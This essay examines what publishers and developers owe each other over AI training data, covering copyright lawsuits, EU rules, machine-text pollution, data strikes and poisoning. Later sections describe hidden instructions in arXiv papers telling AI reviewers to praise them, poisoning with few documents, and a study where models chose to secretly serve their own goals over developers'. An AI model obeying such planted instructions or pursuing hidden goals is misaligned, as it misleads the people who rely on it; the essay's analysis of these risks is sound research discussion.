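The Authors Guild and The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now hearing their cases together with several others. Hendrix reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main question without a trial. The authors' case involves 212 books by writers such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers claim 10.8 million works.

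American courts decide whether training was fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market.

OpenAI argues that authors wrote their books for people to read, while it used them to find statistical patterns in language. It says its models almost never reproduce the books, so they don't replace them. An economist it hired found no general fall in sales of the authors' books after ChatGPT appeared, and no significant difference between their sales and those of books OpenAI hadn't used. OpenAI rejects the complaint about lost licence fees as circular, because an author has no claim to a fee if the use was fair.

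The Authors Guild (2026) asks the court to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft broke the law by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other. In the headings of their brief, the authors also argue that the companies valued books for their expressive qualities and licensed some of them. The news publishers say that training and retrieval serve the same purpose as their articles, which is to inform readers. In Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times adds that earlier rulings in developers' favor don't apply because the authors in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work.

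OpenAI and the news publishers disagree about payment, but each has given producers a reason to think that one producer's refusal to give access matters little. OpenAI says that any given work is an "infinitesimally small part of the whole", and that negotiating a licence would cost far more than the work adds. If so, an author does no noticeable harm by withholding her book from training. The news publishers say that OpenAI's own experts admit the models could have learned general patterns without news articles. If that is right, a newspaper that refuses training deprives users of little, although they may still need its articles for retrieval.

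The American government supports OpenAI. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, calls training extraordinarily transformative. In law, a transformative use is one with a new purpose. The statement notes that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and says that she did not owe him damages whenever she published. It also treats training and output as separate uses, so reproducing an article in a chatbot's output might be illegal even if training on the article was not.

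The government has its own interests here. Its lawyers begin with American dominance in AI and national security, and complain that licence fees would mostly subsidise "old mainstream media companies". Their best point is that copyright exists mainly to benefit the public, not the author. That is a reason to let developers learn from published work, but also to care whether anyone can still afford to produce it. The Didion example doesn't address this second concern, because Hemingway lost no readers when a teenager typed out his stories.

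Knowledge producers are divided. Hendrix lists the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and Authors Alliance on OpenAI's side, and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the writers' group PEN America on the opposing side. The Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side.

Stein had not ruled by mid-November 2026. Other courts have given mixed answers:

- In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse keeping pirated copies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement won final approval in July 2026 and required it to destroy those files, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.
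- The judge in the Meta case suggested that developers will generally have to pay if models flood the market with competing books. OpenAI and the government both say he was wrong about that.
- On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries of court opinions from Thomson Reuters. It was the first ruling on AI training by an American appeals court, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes.

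In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its summaries for a very similar purpose. Ross's search engine did not write new text, so the ruling may not decide the cases about chatbots. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

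### What a ruling would leave open

If Stein decides that training is fair use, OpenAI will not have to pay for it. Publishers will still be free to block its crawlers, just as a homeowner doesn't have to trim the hedge for people who are free to photograph the house from the street. Even the government's lawyers point out that publishers can keep selling access to current and paywalled material, whatever the court decides about training.

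A ruling against OpenAI would settle just as little about what producers owe. It would give authors a claim to money for past copying and probably make developers buy more licences. It would not show that the clinic may keep its guide from patients, because none of the fair use factors covers whether someone will take the wrong treatment if the owner refuses.

Facts belong to everyone in the sense that nobody may stop others from repeating them, but it doesn't follow that the people who find them out have to supply them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* conflates these two ideas. It says the case is about "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone" and accuses the Times of putting its own interests before the public's.

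### What European law requires

The European Union has written more of these duties into law, and nearly all of them fall on developers. Its 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online content, the owner must do so in machine-readable form. This is in effect the opt-out system that the American publishers reject.

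The AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and they must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Both duties took effect in August 2025 for new models, and they also apply to developers who release their models openly.

In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main public and licensed datasets and say whether they used synthetic data or their users' conversations. They also list the most heavily scraped web domains, the top 10% by amount of content, with a shorter list from small companies. The medical publisher can therefore find out whether a developer scraped its site heavily, but not which pages the developer used or how much weight they had. A patient could not learn from the summary whether the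 model was trained on the current guide to his disease.

The summary is about openness, not accuracy. A separate part of the act requires training data to be as free of errors as possible, but only for high-risk systems, such as some medical software. That part does not cover a general chatbot merely because people ask it about their health.

European law requires much less of producers. The closest it comes to a duty to supply data is a rule that lets universities and other research organisations mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research, even if the owner has opted out. Publishers can't override this rule by contract, though they may protect their servers from overload. Producers can therefore refuse companies but have limited power to refuse scientists, which fits the moral arguments better than a rule that treats every crawler alike.

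### What developers cannot buy

The case for holding developers wholly responsible is strongest where good text exists and someone is willing to sell it. If a developer won't pay for checked medical pages and its chatbot then gives wrong doses, the developer alone is to blame.

Developers can pay people to write material that doesn't exist yet, and for a small town's council meetings or a neglected language, this may be the best use of their money. But paying doctors to write about a disease doesn't replace the results of an unpublished trial, which only the people who ran it can release.

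Some material is not for sale. Te Hiku Media, for example, refused to sell its Māori recordings, and a developer that respects the refusal will have less high-quality Māori speech to train on. This need not be anyone's fault. The developer's remaining duty is to test how well its system handles Māori and tell users about its weaknesses.

### Developers who cannot pay

Some developers can also pay much more easily than others. The government's lawyers warn that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them. Public projects such as Apertus would be in the same position as small companies, or in a worse position.

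Copyhype replies that nobody expects engineers, chip makers or power companies to work for free so that small AI companies can compete, and asks why authors should. One difference is that an engineer can't spend the same hour working for two companies, whereas a publisher can give its pages to a public project and still sell them elsewhere. If the project would never have bought a licence, the publisher may lose very little.

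Prices could reflect this. In an invented example, 2,000 publishers each charge a developer $50,000 a year, or $100 million in total. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on licences, but a public project with a budget of $20 million would need five times its budget. If the publishers together charged 0.2% of revenue instead, the company would pay the same and a project that sells nothing would pay nothing. Publishers would need some assurance that companies could not get the text for free through the project.

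### The advantage of starting early

Companies that collected text before 2022 have a different advantage, because their collections contain little machine-written text and predate most publishers' blocks on AI crawlers. The advantage is smaller for ordinary web pages, since anyone can download old Common Crawl snapshots. It is larger for scanned books, private archives, and the conversations that companies running the leading chatbots have collected from users since then.

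Respecting opt-outs can widen the gap between older companies and newcomers. Fan and colleagues removed pages whose owners had opted out, including pages that crawlers had copied years earlier. A newcomer that does the same gives up text that older companies have already used to train their models. If nobody asks those companies to make up for it, the developers who have copied the least will face the strictest rules.

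A publisher that blocks every crawler to protest against the largest companies may hardly affect them, because they already have its archive, and may do more harm to a university building a public model. The publisher could make an exception for the university. The large companies could also help by sharing their cleaned copies of text that is out of copyright, though they have no right to pass on the publisher's text.

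### Sharing responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that "which party is responsible?" is often the wrong question. Her example, in work that led to the posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), is clothing made in sweatshops. The factory owner can blame competition, the retailer can blame its customers' wish for low prices, and the shopper needs clothes. Each follows normal rules, but together they maintain a system that harms the workers.

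Young argues that everyone who contributes to such a system shares a responsibility to change it, mostly by acting with others. This responsibility concerns future action and does not depend on guilt. How much a person should do depends on their power over the system, their gains from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

When a paper is retracted, for example, a journal can mark the retraction, a database can list it and a developer can check the list, but patients are protected only if all three do their part. Developers have the most power and gain the most, so on Young's view they should do the most. Publishers have trade bodies that could agree on common formats and low prices for public projects. Patients' groups have the strongest interest, and they could test chatbots with questions about their own diseases and publish the mistakes.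 Young thinks that even the victims of a system share responsibility for changing it, which is easier to accept if responsibility doesn't imply blame.

Her view has a weakness, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out in the book's foreword. If nobody is to blame for failing to take up a shared responsibility, people can put it off forever. After a while, we should say that those who keep putting it off have done wrong. A developer is at fault, and no longer just shares a responsibility, if it has known for years that its models repeat retracted findings and has left them in its training data when it could easily have removed many of them.

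### Whether a fair offer creates a duty to sell

Even if developers must pay for good data, their offer would not normally oblige producers to accept the money. A woman whose neighbour offers a fair price for her house can say no.

But her house is not the only one in town, and nobody will fall ill if she keeps it. Shipping is a closer comparison. Under the 1989 salvage convention, a captain must help people in danger at sea if he can do so without serious danger to his own ship and crew. He may charge for saving the ship and its cargo, but a court can change the contract if the rescued crew signed it while in danger and its terms are unfair.

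The clinic's position is similar. In the earlier hypothetical, opening its guide would cost it $20,000 a year. If a developer offers $25,000 for retrieval, the clinic can no longer say that it can't afford to help, and patients will suffer if it refuses. It ought to accept unless it has another serious reason to refuse, such as evidence that the chatbot garbles the guide's advice. If it demands $5 million because no one else has the guide, it is behaving like the greedy captain.

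The medical publisher has no duty to accept the same offer for its aspirin page, because patients can get the information elsewhere. It may refuse because it dislikes the company, or for no reason at all. A fair offer removes one excuse for withholding something that people badly need, but it doesn't make them need it.

Payment also doesn't resolve objections that aren't about price. A newspaper may worry that it will report less freely on a company that pays a third of its budget. It could still sell the archive to several developers on the same published terms, so that it doesn't depend much on any one of them. Te Hiku would give the same answer at twice the price per hour, because its contributors did not record their voices for sale.

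## Duties about what one publishes: pollution, sabotage and writing for machines

A medical publisher may owe nobody access to its pages, but it can still do wrong by publishing false information. If it posts the wrong dose of a drug, someone may take that dose, whether they read it on the site or in a chatbot's answer. The duty not to mislead readers is a negative one and much older than AI. But AI has made it easier to break, because anyone can now produce thousands of pages, and a page that almost nobody visits can affect the answers many people get from chatbots.

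### Unmarked machine text

Models write a growing share of the web. The complaint is about text that a model wrote and nobody checked, posted where people expect checking. Much of what models write wrongs nobody. If a doctor writes a page about headaches and has a chatbot tidy the grammar, for example, her readers lose nothing when she doesn't mention it.

1. People rely on places such as encyclopedias and scientific archives because they expect that somebody competent has looked at what appears there.
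2. Unchecked machine text contains more errors than those places normally do.
3. Without a label, neither readers nor developers can easily tell it from the rest.
4. Whoever posts it therefore either leads others to rely on a check that never happened or leaves the checking to someone else.
5. It is wrong to do this when labelling the text, or not posting it, would cost almost nothing.

The second premise may become false as models improve, and it is probably already false on some subjects. A label would still be useful, because agreement between sources is evidence only if they are independent. If one chatbot writes on ten pages that a drug is safe, a reader who sees no label can't tell this from the separate opinions of ten doctors. A developer that gives more weight to claims found on many pages has the same problem.

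Labels don't reduce the burden of checking. If a machine-translated article takes a minute to post and half an hour to correct, someone who posts for an hour creates 30 hours of work for other people.

### Wikipedias in small languages

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and some have only a few active editors. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an indigenous language of Canada. It estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated text.

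Bad translations on Wikipedia can lead to more bad translations, because models trained on them translate badly and people post the output as new pages. Translation models learn a small language from whatever text is online, and much of that may be Wikipedia. A 2020 estimate put Wikipedia's share at more than half of the training data for models translating some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In 2022 a German team found that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

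Nobody has measured how far this has gone, partly because developers keep most of their training data secret. But the conditions are much worse than in English. In Dohmatob and colleagues' simple model, the lasting error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so it is far larger when machines have written half the text.

Wikimedia's Language Committee has accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* explains that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although about 60,000 people speak the language, and that machine translators had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent it. Closing the edition keeps out new nonsense, but it can't remove the old pages from datasets that developers already have.

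Most of the people who posted these translations probably meant well, but that is a poor excuse for those who cannot read the language, since they cannot tell whether they have posted a useful article or gibberish. By contrast, a translator who speaks Greenlandic and corrects the software's draft saves time and adds good text to a language that has very little.

The same act also does less harm where more people can repair the damage. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written article text, but they still allow machine translation from other editions. Even large editions have trouble with machine translation. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that editors had restricted some contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the software had added errors.

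### Flooding a preprint server

Scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before other scientists have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check only that a submission is a proper piece of research in the right category. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time, which Boboris calls a stopgap.

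arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it, so its objection is not to machine text as such. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council. He says that a fairly small proportion of authors send in large numbers of low-quality papers, and that careful authors may wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also complains about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who cut one study into several papers.

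A thin paper that is accurate and declares its use of AI may not harm a model trained on it. Its author mainly wrongs the moderators and the other authors in the queue. Scientists who object when crawlers slow down Wikipedia should recognise the problem, because a person who submits ten thin papers also takes far more than a fair share of a service that others maintain for free.

Invented content carries a separate penalty on arXiv. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist. This penalty is better targeted than the cap because it affects only people who failed to check. But it catches only the most careless of them, since an author who removes the invented references and leaves the invented results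 will probably escape it.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on volunteers' time rather than on how much science people are doing. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may honestly produce more than two good papers a month, and even rejected submissions count towards her limit. The cap does burden people who did nothing wrong. But moderators' time is limited, and before the cap arXiv was already rationing it through delays. SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, rationed by subject. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and allow time to write a policy. That kept out good papers because of their topic, which seems harder to defend than a limit that treats every submitter alike.

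The cap may also be easy to avoid, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. A cap also can't replace an author's own judgment about whether a paper is worth anyone's time.

### Data strikes

Pollution usually results from carelessness, but some producers want to make models worse on purpose, or at least to threaten to do so, because they object to how developers have treated them.

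The mildest way is a data strike, in which many producers withdraw their content together until a developer meets a demand, such as payment or credit. In 2019 the computer scientists Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes by users of recommendation systems and concluded that the strikes could be effective.

Even if each publisher may refuse access, it doesn't follow that all of them may refuse together. When five reliable sites cover a subject and decide independently, at least one will probably stay open. A strike deliberately closes all five, so no publisher in it can say that users have four other sites to rely on. A strike puts pressure on a developer only if its chatbot's answers get worse, or soon would.

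Rail strikes hurt passengers too, but most people think they are sometimes justified. A strike is easier to justify if the demand is fair, the strikers give notice, and they keep emergency services running. Doctors who strike usually continue to treat emergencies. Medical publishers could likewise close their archives to training while letting chatbots retrieve warnings about dangerous drugs. This exception would reduce the publishers' bargaining power only slightly, because developers already have much of the old text and would mainly lack new text.

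A data strike is also carried out openly. The developer knows what is missing, can tell users about it, and can end the strike by negotiating, after which the pages become available again.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means publishing material designed to worsen the models trained on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to affect models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the models had learned from. The study did not test whether so few documents could teach a model a false drug dose. But a poisoner can hardly argue that 250 pages are too few to matter, as a publisher often can when it withholds one page about aspirin among the dozens that exist.

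The best-known case for poisoning training data comes from visual art. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago have made two free tools for artists. Glaze makes it harder for a model to imitate an artist's style. Nightshade, released in January 2024, can damage what a model learns about ordinary things, so that someone who asks for a picture of a dog may get a cat. Its makers say they want to make unlicensed training expensive enough that developers prefer to buy licences.

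An artist can defend altering her picture on the grounds that it is hers. She has asked developers not to use it, but they can ignore her robots.txt file, and a lawsuit would cost more than she earns. If a company takes the altered picture anyway, the company is responsible for the consequences.

Whether people may sabotage their own work to stop it being copied depends largely on who gets hurt. A farmer whose apples a trader keeps stealing may dye them blue so that nobody will buy them, but she may not poison them, because her right to defend herself against the trader does not extend to harming his customers. Glaze is like the dye, since it protects the artist's own style and leaves the rest of the model alone. Nightshade does harm strangers, but only by giving them a bad picture, which they will usually notice. A publisher that planted false drug doses would be like a farmer who poisoned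 her apples, because it would endanger patients who copied nothing and have no way to notice the error.

Poisoners may reply that developers will filter out the false doses before they reach a patient. But if the filters always worked, poisoning would protect the publisher only by making filtering more expensive. To protect her further, the poisoned data would have to get past the filters and damage models, which would hurt the people who use them.

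The damage is also hard to limit to the intended target. Common Crawl may copy the page, and a university with no part in the dispute may train a public model on it. Other websites may repeat the false dose to human readers. Even if the publisher and the developer later reach an agreement, nobody can recall the copies.

A developer that fails to catch a planted falsehood may well be negligent, but the person who planted it is still to blame, just as someone who tampers with a medicine bottle is still to blame when the pharmacist misses the broken seal. The developer can deserve a lot of blame without the person who planted the falsehood deserving any less.

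Producers can also resist developers without deceiving anyone. They can block crawlers at the server, sue, or hide harmless phrases in their text to find out who has trained on it. In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, introduced a system that slows crawlers that ignore a site's rules by leading them through a maze of irrelevant pages. A model generates the pages, but Cloudflare said it kept them factually accurate to avoid spreading misinformation.

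### Why some writers address AI

Some producers try to get their work into models, unlike those who try to keep theirs out. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) recommends this in his column *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*. He tells writers to treat AIs as part of their audience, and one reason he gives is to teach them. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reports that he also wants more influence over the world and thinks writing for AIs is probably a person's best chance of intellectual immortality.

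The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *You Should Write More Online*. He thinks that much of the value of writing now comes from getting facts, values and preferences into language models, and that early text may shape later models that learn from synthetic data. In his view, people who stop posting are erasing themselves from the future. He would pay to make sure his website was in the training data, and he uploads thoroughly documented code so that models will become more useful to him.

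In *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, published in The Technium, technology writer Kevin Kelly predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their books, because a work that models haven't been trained on will be practically unknown. He wants his own books to be textbooks for AI, and expects authors to adopt an "AI-friendly" style with clear structure and explicit arguments.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that writing for AIs will have much effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he says he would be glad if a chatbot referred a thousand people to one of his posts, but he expects such work to be useful only for a few years, until AIs can review the evidence just as well themselves. He also doubts that an argument for, say, atheism would make models more atheist. Companies train their models to be neutral about religion, whatever the original text said. Even if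 they didn't, one essay would be a tiny fraction of everything people have written on the subject. And an AI clever enough to work out the answer itself would not need the essay. An essay could therefore affect only a model that is swayed by good arguments but could not have found them alone.

Alexander is probably right about atheism, but a subject with almost no other sources is different. When a nurse writes the first clear account of a new side effect, a model has little else to learn about it from. Even a clever model could not work out the side effect by reasoning alone, because somebody had to observe it in patients.

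He is also unsure that a writer should want to change an AI's values. He distinguishes basic ideas such as freedom and fairness, which let people with different aims live together, from each person's own idea of a good life. An AI that took human opinions seriously at all would presumably have the basic ideas already, and no one should impose their own idea of a good life on others. This is a good reason for modesty about tastes and ways of life, but it is less persuasive about the basic ideas, because people still disagree over what fairness requires and need arguments about it whether or not an AI is reading.

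### Self-interest and duty

None of these writers shows that a person who stays silent does wrong. Influence and being remembered benefit the author, who may choose to give them up. Gwern calls those who withdraw short-sighted or risk-averse, which accuses them of imprudence rather than wrongdoing. *The American Scholar* calls the wish to be forgotten an honourable instinct and possibly a right.

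Gwern comes closer to claiming a duty in an interview that The American Scholar quotes. He compares writing to voting on what AI will become, and says that people who don't write are "kind of abdicating the future". The magazine adds that people vote for moral reasons even when they expect to have little effect. It also quotes Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, who suspects that human influence on much smarter AIs might be uninspiringly small.

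Voting is a poor comparison for writing training data, because each voter has one vote, while writers who publish more text have more influence. Speakers of large languages also have far more influence than speakers of small ones. Alexander mentions a strategy of publishing 5,000 novels on a single theme, which would be ballot stuffing if writing were voting.

Teaching is a better basis for a duty. Gwern suggests that writers ask, "is this useful for an LLM to learn?" The answer is no for the thousandth introduction to aspirin, but yes for the nurse's account of a new side effect, because patients need the information. She may have a duty to report it, but that duty would come from the patients' need, and a report to the drug agency might fulfil it.

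If authors could buy a place in the training data, as Kelly predicts, a drug company would outbid the clinic with the guide to a rare disease. Users would then be reading an advertisement without knowing it. A developer that accepted such payments should at least disclose which texts it was paid to include.

### Informing a model and manipulating it

Public relations firms already write for chatbots. According to *The American Scholar*, they recommend a clear structure and many formatted headings, and Cowen thinks it may help to be nice to the models, in case they favour people who praise them.

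An author can test such advice by asking whether her method would still work if the chatbot's users knew about it. A publisher that puts a date and a plain heading on every dosage page passes, since both also help human readers. Flattery fails, because any influence it gains for the page has nothing to do with whether the page is true, and users who knew this would trust the answer less. A company that repeats one claim on 300 websites under different names also fails, as does a government that does so for propaganda. Their method works only as long as readers or software take the websites for independent sources.

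In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers on arXiv contained instructions, hidden from human readers, for AI systems to review them favourably. A professor at Waseda University defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. The practice would be easier to defend if it only exposed those reviewers, but an instruction to praise the paper also rewards its author when a reviewer falls for it.

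Even if nobody can wrong a model, tricks like these wrong the people who rely on it.

### Dangerous details

So far the harmful text has been false, unchecked or deceptive. Some true and valuable text may also make models more dangerous.

Scientists have long had to consider whether publishing their work could cause harm. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The following March it recommended publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually give its maker time to fix it before they publish. These are duties to the public, and they don't depend on whether anyone trains language models.

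AI makes duties about what one publishes harder to fulfil. A chatbot can explain to a beginner what only a specialist could once follow. It can also combine details from ten papers, none of which is dangerous alone. Nobody who wrote one of those papers could have foreseen this, but a developer can test the finished model to see what it can do.

Developers can also filter out the material. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, left material about cyberattacks out of the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filtering is unlikely to remove a whole skill such as hacking, because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which developers will want to keep. It may work better against specific facts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which careful filtering left models with very little knowledge of particular technical topics.

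Filtering a text out of training data has a great advantage over withholding it from publication, because people can still read it. If a security researcher withholds an account of an attack, the engineers who could defend against it can't read it either. In most cases, then, authors should follow the established rules of their field and let developers decide what a model should learn. But they should hold back details that would be too dangerous in a stranger's hands, because a developer's filter can't stop a stranger from reading the page, and some developers will not filter at all.

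### Stories about misbehaving AI

Novelists have imagined treacherous machines for about a century, and researchers now publish many reports of real models that lie or cheat in tests. Since a model learns to predict text, it might learn from these stories and reports that AIs lie and cheat. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

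The team trained the first version on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed about 9% of the documents, covering most text about AI and text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they added news reports, research papers, fiction and other documents that models had written about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data.

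The team then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. About two-thirds of the scenarios resembled those in the added documents. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action.

| Training data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
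|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that models are trained on therefore affects how they answer such questions. But adding bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to unfamiliar scenarios, while adding good examples had a large effect in both familiar and unfamiliar ones. The versions trained on good examples did modestly worse on tests of general ability, scoring 2 to 4 points lower on average.

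These differences changed when the team trained each version further to act as a helpful assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had learned from good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The version that had learned from bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. Similarly, Kenneth Li and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that including toxic forum posts in a small model's training data made its toxicity easier to reduce later. But the benefit is not reliable, because some of the ways Tice and colleagues added bad examples later in training made the finished assistant worse.

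The experiment has clear limits. It measured choices between two written options, which are much easier to measure than real behaviour. The models were far smaller than leading ones, and the team had the resources to train each version only once. The removed text also included ordinary news and research about AI, so the drop from 45% to 31% does not isolate the effect of frightening stories.

### Whether authors should hold back

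Suppose a novelist writing about a machine that deceives its makers worries that models will learn from her book. The bad examples in the experiment totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, the length of roughly 40,000 novels. Together they raised the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points in familiar scenarios but did not raise it in others. Her book will have no detectable effect, and giving it up would deprive her readers of a novel.

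Researchers who report that a real model cheated have even less reason to keep quiet, because developers can't fix faults they don't know about. Describing bad behaviour also does not seem to be the main problem, since in many of the experiment's good examples the AI considers the harmful action and explains why it will not take it.

Developers are in a much better position to act, because they can leave frightening text out of a model's training without taking it away from human readers. This evidence suggests it would be better still to add good examples and leave the rest alone. In some of their experiments, Tice and colleagues used stories about AIs that behave well, which a group called Hyperstition had collected. A writer who offers such stories openly is not manipulating anyone, because the developer knows what they are for and can decline them. It would be manipulative to scatter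 them across the web under invented names so that crawlers would pick them up.

A few kinds of text call for some care from those who publish them. A model that has learned the answers to a safety test can pass it without being safe, and Tice and colleagues warn that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is being monitored. Makers of AI tests often include a standard string of characters so that developers can find the material and leave it out of training data. Adding the string takes one line and hides nothing from human readers, so researchers who publish either kind of material ought to include it, even though, like robots.txt, it works only if developers choose to respect it.
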